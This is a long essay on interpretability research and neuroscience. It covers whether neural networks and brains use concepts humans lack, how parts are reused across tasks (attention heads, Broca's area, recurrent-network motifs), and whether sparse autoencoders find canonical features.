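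They also trained a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. This is closer to a model-native category, since people have no everyday word for it, but my description would do as a definition.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it is a better place to look for categories that people lack. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for directions that separate two sets of positions, such as those on a line of play AlphaZero preferred and those on a line it rejected.

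They then applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if this student then did better on new positions of the same kind. To test for novelty, they checked that the concept was easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

In the final test, four grandmasters who had all won world titles looked for the best move in puzzles based on the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

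All four players improved, and because the last puzzles were new, memory for particular positions can't explain the gains. But the numbers are small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzles. The study also describes no control group. The players may have improved because they warmed up, or because they learned that the right answer in this experiment was often a move that looked wrong. A group that saw AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions would have helped rule out these explanations.

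Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim take the study to show that the concepts were alien but learnable. The study gives some reason to think people can learn a model-native category from examples before anyone has named it. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's categories people could learn, because the first filter had already removed those that another network couldn't learn.

Chess also provides some evidence that familiar concepts fade inside a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. The lower accuracy doesn't show that new concepts replace the human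 ones, because the later layers may be discarding information that no longer helps to choose a move.

### More distinctions than descriptions

The grandmasters could apparently learn what AlphaZero knew. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a stronger possibility, that language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept at all. They call these xeno-representations, and they begin with an argument that there is plenty of room for them:

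1. A state is the list of activations at one point in the network.
2. A property is any set of states. "The refusal feature is above 5" picks out one such set, and so does an arbitrary jumble of states.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may include mathematics and computer code. All possible descriptions can therefore go into a single numbered list.
4. If there are infinitely many states, the sets of states can't go into such a list, by a theorem of Georg Cantor's.
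5. So some properties have no description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. Someone could therefore describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list may be impossibly long. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about 10⁷⁰ labels of 15 words, so almost none of the properties can have its own label of that length.

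The same is true of ten light switches, and nobody thinks light switches have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues say that most properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

The infinite version of the argument shows even less. Any network that runs on a computer is a finite program, so every distinction it uses has a finite description, namely the part of the program that computes it. No such network could use the properties that the argument proves indescribable. Counting can't settle the important question of whether the distinctions a network does use have descriptions short and familiar enough for people to grasp.

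Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument, which is about how researchers search. They compare the problem to Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen alien life if there is so much room for it. Most methods for studying networks, including probes, start from something people can already name, and even researchers who use SAEs often judge a feature by whether it has a coherent label. Such methods would find mostly familiar concepts whether or not networks contained others, so their success is weak evidence that networks contain nothing unfamiliar.

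Language models are a less promising place than AlphaZero to look for distinctions that people do not make, because they learn mainly from text that people wrote. For this reason, Pierucci and colleagues expect the models' categories to overlap largely with human ones, though not necessarily completely.

### Finding a representation before understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers identify a representation when they can locate it reliably, say when it is active and change the model's behaviour by intervening on it. To interpret it, they also have to express in human concepts what it distinguishes. Similarly, biologists have described the rhythm and tempo of sperm whale calls without knowing what most of the calls are for.

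Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the network might be tracking something more specific. Researchers could still learn which inputs activate the feature, which other features resemble it, and what happens when they increase its activation.

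They would look for three signs of a xeno-representation. It should appear reliably across many contexts, intervening on it should have specific effects, and attempts to describe it should give weak or unstable results. They add sensible precautions, such as comparing the effects with those of random directions and testing them on data not used in the search.

An ordinary polysemantic unit could also show all three signs. Neuron 55 responds reliably to cats and cars, suppressing it would probably affect how the network classifies both, and no single label fits it. Superposition explains this without assuming that the network has a concept people lack. The "coff" feature also looked odd until someone noticed the word piece, and the "like" experiment showed that a model can badly describe a distinction that is easy to state.

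A fourth test would be to turn a feature up in the different contexts where it is active. If the feature represents one unfamiliar category, this should have the same kind of effect in all of them. If it is a mixture of, say, cats and cars, its effect on later layers may depend on whether other signs of a cat or of a car are present. Passing this test wouldn't show that people could never understand the category. Pierucci and colleagues propose a research programme and do not report having found a xeno-representation.

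### Naming 270 groups of features

Ordinary words may go a long way, and the best evidence for this comes from Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They borrowed a method from brain mapping, in which researchers divide the cortex into parcels that respond alike, and applied it to SAE features:

1. They collected 5,683 conference papers on language models and extracted 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and verification, along with the benchmark datasets that tested them.
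2. They ran the benchmark questions and answers through each model and recorded how active its SAE features were in each sentence of the answers.
3. They grouped features with similar patterns of activity into parcels, and settled on 270 for their main model, Gemma2-2B.
4. They used automated labelling to give each parcel a name, such as "Contradiction Analysis" or "Country Identification", and a description.

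A language model used the descriptions to predict which parcels would be most active in 40 held-out datasets. Its predictions were better than those based on random groups of features, single neurons or keywords alone. The descriptions could have failed this test, so their success is evidence that they capture something about the parcels.

Interventions gave further support. Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability reduced the probability of correct answers on its tasks more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. Amplifying single parcels also tended to move the model's answers towards the parcels' descriptions. This evidence is weaker because Sun and colleagues took each example's best score over several intervention strengths and excluded examples where the text didn't change.

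Their most striking result was on a benchmark of harmful requests, where adjusting a few parcels raised the rate of correct refusals from 38.3% to 98.6%. But they chose these parcels by comparing the model's activity when it refused with its activity when it complied, so the intervention would have worked equally well with unnamed parcels.

### How much the benchmarks decide

Sun and colleagues' results depend on people's choices. The SAEs for Gemma2-2B have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. The analysis kept only features that were active in more than 3% of the benchmark sentences, and a further filter removed the less selective half. A feature for something that the benchmarks rarely involve would therefore be excluded before the grouping began. Two remaining features with different functions could still end up in one parcel if no benchmark separated them.

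Even the number of parcels depended partly on how well they could be described in English. Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and scored each division, with 40% of the score for clustering quality, 30% for the quality of the parcels' descriptions and 30% for how little the descriptions overlapped. A division that matched the network well would have lost points if its parcels had no good English names. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the description scores only helped them choose how finely to divide the features and were not independent validation.

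The same language model wrote the descriptions and made the predictions from them. The case of "lack" makes this a reason for caution, since a description could mean one thing to a model and another to a person. Three people checked 60 of the 270 descriptions, which partly answers the concern.

The study shows that familiar words can predict much of what these parcels do on tasks like the benchmarks. It can't show that the network has no other categories, because the method was likely to miss them. The philosophers' objection that brain databases arrive already sorted applies here too. A more revealing version would group features by their activity on ordinary text and choose the number of groups without looking at descriptions. Researchers could then count the stable groups that no description predicts well.

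Sun and colleagues are cautious about equating human and machine functions. A task that requires a person to remember something may only require a language model to look back at text still in its context, so they would call what the model does contextual retrieval rather than memory. This is a modest revision of the categories that uses existing words.

### Categories that people put in by hand

Researchers also group features by hand. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, examine Anthropic's study of how a Claude 3.5 model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The Anthropic researchers traced the features involved and grouped related ones into "supernodes", such as one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. The resulting diagram shows the model going from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

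People supplied larger categories because the automated method had split some features in ways they couldn't interpret. Pafla and colleagues call this contribution "ontological scaffolding". It risks what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error, in which researchers impose their own assumptions on a system and then mistake them for a discovery. Some of those confusing splits might have been model-native distinctions that the grouping hid. The method also gave interpretable diagrams for only about 35% of prompts, and these may be the ones where the model's steps most resemble a person's.

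This is a good reason to doubt that "Texas" is the network's own category, but not to dismiss the diagram. Although the researchers chose which features went into the Texas group, they could have found that suppressing it had no effect on the answer "Austin", which would have shown that the diagram was wrong. Even if an intervention succeeds, another grouping might have done as well or better.

Pafla and colleagues think an explanation should give people something they can change with predictable results. They contrast the reasons a chatbot gives with a simple clinical score, where a nurse who changes one test result knows exactly how the total will change. New words meet this standard fairly well, since a user can put one in a request and see whether the answer changes as expected.

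Sun and colleagues named their groups after forming them, so every group got a name. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) fixed the human categories first, using a list of skills from cognitive science sorted under functions such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to label which skills the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. To find which modules (large blocks of weights) mattered for each dataset, they pruned three Llama models, removing the weights that seemed least necessary for that dataset.

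They then grouped skills that relied on similar modules. The groups didn't match the predefined functions at any level of pruning. In further training, training only the modules linked to the relevant skills changed those modules' weights the most, but didn't clearly improve accuracy over training the same number of random modules. Training all the modules worked best.

This is weaker evidence against the human categories than it appears, because Bhandari and colleagues linked skills to modules only through the datasets. For each skill and module, they multiplied how often a dataset required the skill by how much the module mattered for that dataset, then summed over the datasets. If ChatGPT had listed "reasoning" and "working memory" for exactly the same questions, the two skills would have had identical links to every module, whatever was happening in the network. The groups may therefore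 partly reflect how ChatGPT labels questions.

The training result is harder to explain away, but it doesn't show that the categories are wrong either. A module in these models contains millions of weights and probably many overlapping features, so the skills could be good categories even if no module specialises in them.

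## Whether a part used in many tasks does one thing or several

A module, brain region or neuron can take part in many tasks for different reasons, and the right way to revise our account of what it does depends on the reason. For example, if a patch of cortex is active both when people read maps and when they do sums, there are at least four possible explanations.

- The patch may perform one operation that both tasks need, such as comparing two sizes. Its label should then name the operation and not the tasks, so researchers have to change their categories.
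- Two unrelated functions may share the patch, either because it contains two smaller patches or because its cells store more features than they have room to keep apart. "Map reading" and "arithmetic" may be perfectly good categories, and researchers need a different unit.
- Each cell may respond to some mixture of conditions, and later stages may combine many such cells to make distinctions that no single cell makes. A label for one cell is then of little use, and researchers should describe what the later stages can get from the whole population.
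- The patch may do one thing with maps and another with sums, depending on which other areas are active. Researchers can keep the unit and the categories, but they have to include the context in the label and in any inference from the patch's activity.

A record of when the patch is active could look the same in all four cases, so researchers also need to know what the rest of the system does with the activity. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate the information that a part carries from the use that other parts make of it. One of their examples is the fusiform face area. People often see faces in electric outlets, so suppose the area responds to an outlet just as it does to a face. If we judge the area by what activates it, it represents "a face or an outlet", which sounds like two functions. If its job is to find faces, the response to outlets is a mistake.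 Stimulating the area makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition in particular, which supports the second description. So something that activates a part may have nothing to do with its function.

Interventions can also help separate the four explanations. If one operation serves both tasks, changing the part's activity should affect each task in the way expected from that operation. If unrelated functions share the part, researchers should be able to remove one function and leave the other intact. If a mixture is useful, removing it should damage whatever depends on the combination. Silencing the "two circles" neuron in the matching example would stop the monkey from matching the pictures, although other cells would still show what each picture was. If the function depends on context, the same activity should have different effects when other parts change.

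### Two kinds of tissue in Broca's area

Anderson suggested in 2010 that Broca's area might perform one operation in all its uses. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012), Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher tested whether the area is a single unit by analysing each person's brain separately.

Forty people read sentences and lists of made-up words, and after each one they said whether a particular item had been in it. The researchers searched each person's Broca's area for tissue that was more active for sentences than for made-up words, which should include any tissue specialised for language. They also searched for tissue that was more active for made-up words, because that task was harder and should engage tissue that responds to mental effort in general. They then measured how both kinds of tissue responded to six other tasks, each with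 an easier and a harder version. Between 13 and 16 people did each task.

At least 90% of people had each kind of tissue, and the two kinds were next to each other. The table shows how much more active the tissue was in the harder version of four of the tasks, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal.

| Task | Language tissue, front | Language tissue, rear | General-purpose tissue, front | General-purpose tissue, rear |
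|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Spatial memory | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Verbal memory | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Stroop test | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The two tasks left out of the table gave the same pattern as arithmetic. In the front part of Broca's area, the language tissue showed no significant increase with difficulty in any of the six tasks. In the rear part, it showed a significant increase for verbal memory and the Stroop test, which both use words or digits. The general-purpose tissue responded to difficulty in every task, though the increase for verbal memory wasn't significant in the front part.

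Broca's area is therefore at least two units with different functions, so a single label for all of it would be a mistake. The experiment didn't include preparing movements or watching other people act, so it doesn't account for every use that Anderson listed. Fedorenko and colleagues leave open which kind of tissue is responsible for earlier findings about imitation.

Their result also matters for surveys such as Anderson's count of 1,469 experiments, which pool results by location in a standard brain. As a simplified example, suppose each brain is a row of numbered positions. In Ann's brain, positions 1 to 4 deal with language and 5 to 8 with effort. Everything is two positions further along in Ben's brain, and four in Cara's. Position 5 then deals with effort in Ann, and with language in Ben and Cara. Averaged across the three people, it looks two-thirds language and one-third effort,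 which gives it a diversity score of 0.92 out of 1, although it does only one thing in each person.

*The Extended Language Network*, a study of 772 people, attributes differences in how selective language areas appear to the use of a fixed set of positions, which will include, for any one person, some tissue that doesn't respond to language and perhaps some that responds to any demanding task. This affects what can be concluded from Bulut (2023), *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, which pooled published experiments to find out which areas tend to be active along with each of three subdivisions of Broca's area. Each subdivision tended to be active along with both a language network, in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and a general-purpose one. Each may switch between the two networks, as Klein or Burnston might expect,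 but the results would be the same if each subdivision contained two patches, each with its own network.

The surveys were still right that some tissue is active in many kinds of task, since the general-purpose tissue is, even in a single person. But the original question remains for this smaller piece of cortex, which may perform one operation in all of those tasks or several. Saying that it responds to difficulty describes when it is active, not what it computes, which Fedorenko and colleagues say is still to be discovered. There may also be more than one kind of difficulty. In *Distinct Neural Correlates of Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Demand*, the activity of an area in the right frontal lobe depended on how demanding a language task was, but the area belonged neither to the language network nor to the network that responded to difficult perceptual tasks.

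The language network seems to have a more stable function than the word-form patch, whose preference for words reversed between tasks. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read sentences and made-up words under six conditions, from simply reading to answering questions about the meaning. In each person, the same areas responded more to sentences than to made-up words in every condition, though their response was somewhat stronger when the task required thinking about meaning. The general-purpose network responded to both sentences and made-up words whenever people had a task to do, so a researcher who compared a language task with rest could mistake general-purpose areas for language areas.

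### Attention heads that pass information along

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in an artificial network. Language models contain attention heads, components that look back at earlier tokens and carry information from them to the current position. A team had earlier worked out which heads in the language model GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a ring to". Roughly, the circuit works like this:

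1. Some heads detect that "Ben" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this signal to make later heads attend less to "Ben".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Ann", and copy it into the answer.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared this with a task in which the model reads about three coloured objects and must name the colour of one. To find the important heads, they ran a larger version of GPT-2 on two inputs with different answers, copied one head's output from one run to the other, and measured how much the answer changed. Of the 32 heads that were most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both, including the main mover heads. In the colour task, the model did not use the inhibition heads effectively. Instead, three other heads picked out the object in the question and so directed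 the mover heads to its colour.

A large overlap between the components used in two tasks doesn't by itself show that the tasks use the same operation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. The circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers of neurons between the attention layers. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Two tasks may share such a component only because almost everything the model does depends on it, just as two computer programs both depend on the power supply.

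The size of the overlap also depends on the method. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number of components in either circuit. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. A figure like 78% therefore means little without a comparison figure measured in the same way.

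Merullo and colleagues found that a circuit for choosing a plausible end date for a war shared only 17% of its components with the names circuit and 22% with the colour circuit. For a circuit that named capital cities, both figures were 25%. They also intervened on the colour task, where the model chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time and its inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours. They forced the three inhibition heads, and a fourth head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

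The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew which colours were wrong and in effect gave the model the answer. The fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but that improvement almost follows from the head's definition. The inhibition heads are better evidence. Changing only those three raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads, which the researchers hadn't changed, attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works the same way in both tasks, even though the unmodified model barely uses it for colours.

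The mover heads do seem to perform the same operation across tasks, and "copies the word it attends to" is a much better label for them than "finds the indirect object". The label may need to be slightly broader, because in the capitals task some of the same heads attend to "France" and make "Paris" more likely. They pass on information stored at a word's position, which may not be the word itself.

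The two tasks shared fewer heads in larger versions of GPT-2. Among the ten most important heads for each task, the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the important heads from the names task still acted as mover heads in the colour task, and a fifth still lowered the probability of the tokens it attended to. The number of important components two tasks share therefore doesn't establish whether they use the same operation.

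Using smaller units doesn't solve the problem either. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons varied from one example to the next, and only about 4% of those in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. In the one model where they also built circuits from SAE features, those circuits were about as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

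### Heads that are partly shared

Some groups of heads fall between one operation and several. After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", a model is more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads that contribute to this kind of mistake, taking the top 80 for each of 19 relations, such as a country and its capital or a part and its whole. Removing the heads found for one relation should reduce mistakes only on that relation if each has its own mechanism, and equally on all 19 if they share a single one.

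The heads were only partly specialized. Removing a set of heads helped most with the relation used to find it, less with similar relations and least with unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi scored each set by how far its removal undid the effect of the misleading sentence, with 1 meaning completely. A set of 80 heads found by searching all the relations together scored 1.46 on average, slightly better than the 1.40 for sets found for each relation separately. Heads that few of the searches had found scored only 0.08.

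Zheng and Shi conclude that each set contains a shared core and some heads particular to the relation. The scores above 1 mean that removing 80 heads did more than undo the distraction, so the heads probably have other functions too. Removing heads outside the shared core also reduced the mistakes. When the researchers excluded the shared heads and removed the next 80 for each group of relations, the score was still 0.96. "Favours answers that are already in the prompt" is a reasonable label for the core, but the experiment shows only that the heads have similar effects when removed, not that each one performs the same operation.

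There is also some evidence that the function of some heads changes with the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that, on average, 73% of the heads it associates with a task are the same for two styles of prompt, and that these heads produce the same outputs for both. A head used in several tasks may often produce a different output for each. This is consistent with a function that depends on context but doesn't establish one, since a mover head outputs "Ann" in one task and "blue" in another while doing the same thing in both.

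### Adding six and nine

The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas example in 2025 also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the answer's size while others compute its last digit. One last-digit feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it leads to answers ending in 5.

The same feature is active on ordinary text that contains no written sum. One example is a table of astronomical measurements, in which an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is likely to be 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model has to predict the final 5.

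The description "adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" covers the feature's activity in citations, astronomical tables and arithmetic, and would also predict new cases. Someone who labelled the feature from its most obvious topics might list those three instead. A method such as PRISM, which counts a unit as polysemantic if its descriptions have very different meanings, would then probably score it as highly polysemantic. The right repair here is to change the category, and existing words are enough to describe the new one.

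The researchers tested this label by replacing the feature, in the citation, with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is strong evidence because the label predicted a particular wrong answer. However, the test covers only one example. The researchers also say that there is "often" a sum to do when the feature is active, so there may be exceptions.

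How the model uses a sum depends on the context. To complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model uses features for 4 + 5, which would normally make "9" the likely answer. Other features indicate that the calculation has further steps, so the 9 contributes to the correct answer, 27. A researcher who looked only at the final answers might decide that the features for 4 + 5 have two functions. The next step in the circuit shows that they perform one operation with two uses, an example of Anderson's distinction between working and use.

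### Motifs that several tasks share

The shared part can also be a pattern of activity across many units. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained small recurrent networks on 15 tasks like those that neuroscientists give to animals. A recurrent network's activity at one moment feeds into the next, so it can hold information over a delay. In one task, a direction appears and then disappears, and after a delay the network has to respond in the same direction. In another, it has to respond in the opposite direction. An extra input indicates which task to do.

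When its inputs are constant, such a network tends to settle into states where its activity stops changing, called fixed points. In the memory tasks, the fixed points form a ring with a point for every direction, and the network remembers a direction by staying at the point for that direction. Driscoll and colleagues call patterns like this dynamical motifs.

To check whether two tasks use the same ring, they changed the input for one task into the input for the other in small steps and located the fixed points at each step. Between memory tasks, the ring moved smoothly without breaking up, so they counted it as the same ring. They also compared a task that requires a delayed response in the direction opposite the stimulus with one that requires an immediate response in the same direction as the stimulus. There, the relevant fixed point jumped. They concluded that these two tasks don't share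 that fixed point, but they note that it might have moved smoothly along a different path between the two inputs.

They also silenced groups of units. Silencing the group most active while responses were delayed impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. To test whether a network could combine motifs it already had, the researchers held back the task of remembering a direction and responding in the opposite one. They trained networks on other tasks, froze the connections between units, and let them learn only the input that stood for the new task. Networks that had practised just two tasks, one with opposite responses and one with memory, learned the new task about as well as networks that had practised all 14 others. Those that hadn't practised opposite responses learned it much more slowly or not at all.

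Networks that hadn't practised opposite responses could still form a new motif for them through the new input alone, but they kept using the old memory motif to hold the direction. This is good evidence that the ring keeps performing one operation, so "remembers a direction" is a better label for it than the name of any task. The networks may be this neatly organised partly because the experimenters built the 15 tasks out of a few repeated steps. Practice on other tasks usually helped less when a task had a step that no other task shared.

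Whether single units can have such labels depends on the range of activity the network's design allows. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, the units formed clusters that matched the motifs. When units could also have negative activity, the researchers found similar relations between tasks, but the motifs didn't line up with individual units. Labelling units one at a time would therefore reveal clear functions only in the first kind of network. In both kinds, it is better to label the pattern across the population.

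Brain recordings show similar sharing. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. The same subspaces, or sets of directions in the combined activity of many cells, represented information in several tasks, and each task used them differently. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes a shared subspace for keeping information in memory. In the medial prefrontal cortex, greater overlap between subspaces was associated with better performance. A program trained to read the choice from activity during a delay in the task couldn't read the memory of a sound when there was no task, which suggests that the subspace is used only when a task requires it. These recordings show that the brain reuses a representation, but they can't show whether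 later stages treat it the same way each time.

The sharing also has limits. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice between options. The networks used largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks. They used an almost completely separate subspace for the fifth, which required memory because it presented the options one after another.

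### How far neural reuse resembles polysemanticity

Neural reuse and polysemanticity create similar problems for inferring a part's function from its activity, and looking at several parts together can help with both.

Both also depend on how researchers categorize the world. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a natural description for it. By this definition, the feature for adding 6 and 9 represents one concept, although it looks polysemantic to anyone who sorts its examples by topic. The same could be true of a brain region that seems to have several functions.

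Neural reuse and polysemanticity differ in why functions share a part. In Anderson's 2010 theory, tasks share a circuit because they all need the operation it performs. Scherlis and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by limited capacity. On their account, cats and cars would share a neuron because the network lacks room to represent them separately. If both accounts are right, a larger network should have fewer polysemantic neurons but still reuse its operations across tasks.

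The evidence on reuse in larger networks is mixed. Driscoll and colleagues thought small networks might share motifs only to save resources, so they trained networks nearly ten times as large, without the usual noise, and found that these networks also shared motifs. Among GPT-2 models, however, the larger ones had fewer important heads in common between the two language tasks, although the heads played similar roles. A larger network may build several copies of an operation instead of reusing one.

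The two cases also respond differently to intervention. If cats and cars merely overlap in neuron 55, a researcher who knows the right directions should be able to suppress "cat" with little harm to "car". If two tasks depend on one ring of fixed points, a researcher can't destroy the ring for only one of them, and can at most cut one task off from it.

Neural reuse also holds that circuits that already have a use later acquire new ones. Superposition doesn't require this order, since a network can learn all its overlapping features at once. Of these experiments, the closest match to Anderson's idea is the one in which Driscoll and colleagues froze a network's connections and trained a single new input. The old motifs gained a new use through a new connection without changing their own structure, as Anderson proposed for the brain.

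The two ideas also usually apply at different scales. A polysemantic neuron's activation is a single number, while a brain region contains a great many cells, so an attention head or an MLP block is a closer counterpart to a region. Li and Subramani suggest that two tasks may share a block because they rely on different features inside it, and that models may develop general-purpose operations that many tasks need. Both could be true of the same block, and of the general-purpose tissue in Broca's area. Even if such a part is active in many tasks, or many tasks fail without it, that doesn't show which explanation is correct.

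## Whether there is one correct set of units, and whether it fits human concepts

If a network's processing divides into a definite set of parts, researchers can find out that their categories are wrong and correct them. But if there are many equally good ways to divide it, a revised list of categories may be no more correct than the old one. The same is true of brains, though the question is easier to study in networks because researchers can divide the same activations repeatedly and compare the results.

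*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, it is complete, and none of its units can be divided into smaller ones. Many researchers had hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) would find such a set.

### Splitting and absorption

The researcher chooses how many features an SAE has, and the choice affects what the features are. In a small SAE, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, they found three. One responded to letters in base64 strings, one to digits, and one to strings that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It isn't much of a problem in itself, since both descriptions make sense, but it leaves open whether the network has one category here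 or three.

Feature absorption is a worse problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example, credited to Chanin and colleagues, in which one feature represents words that start with L and another represents the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the general one may not be.

Absorption happens because SAE training penalizes feature activity. Suppose the directions for "starts with L" and "lion" are at right angles and each has length 1. Reconstructing the activations for "lion" from both features incurs a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient. If the "lion" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activations alone. The sum has length √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The general feature then represents "starts with L, except for lion and any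 other word that has its own feature", a category nobody would have proposed. A researcher who trusted the label "starts with L" would wrongly conclude, when the feature is inactive, that the network had not registered the first letter.

### Exchanging features between dictionaries

To compare SAEs of different sizes, Leask and colleagues trained eight of them on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. A researcher can move a feature from one SAE to another and see whether the reconstruction improves. They did this in three steps:

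1. For each feature in the larger SAE, find the feature in the smaller one whose output direction is most similar. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. If the best similarity is below 0.7, treat the feature as new and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, remove the similar features from the smaller SAE and put the larger SAE's versions in their place.

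Both adding and swapping improved the reconstruction on average. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these responded to "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs where this feature was active and 2.70 where it was inactive. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, not just representing it more coarsely.

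Some features in larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that the larger SAEs' features were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six features and use two of them to represent a blue square, or it could learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. A larger SAE will tend to learn "blue square" for the same reason that the SAE for our triangle could learn a feature for "A and B".

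They then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 output directions of one of the first SAEs. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split "Rugby" into sports, words starting with R, and Ireland, among others. As a test, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

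This shows that the Einstein feature shares parts with other features, but not that it is only the sum of those parts. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. "Famous German scientist with a name in E" also fits Paul Ehrlich, so whatever distinguishes Einstein may lie in the other 45%. The researchers also chose the second SAE's size and trained it under the same pressure to use few features, so there is no more reason to think its parts are indivisible than to think the features it was trained on are.

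Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random start. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input direction and matching by output direction both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the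 others.

Many of these unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would not have known it was there.

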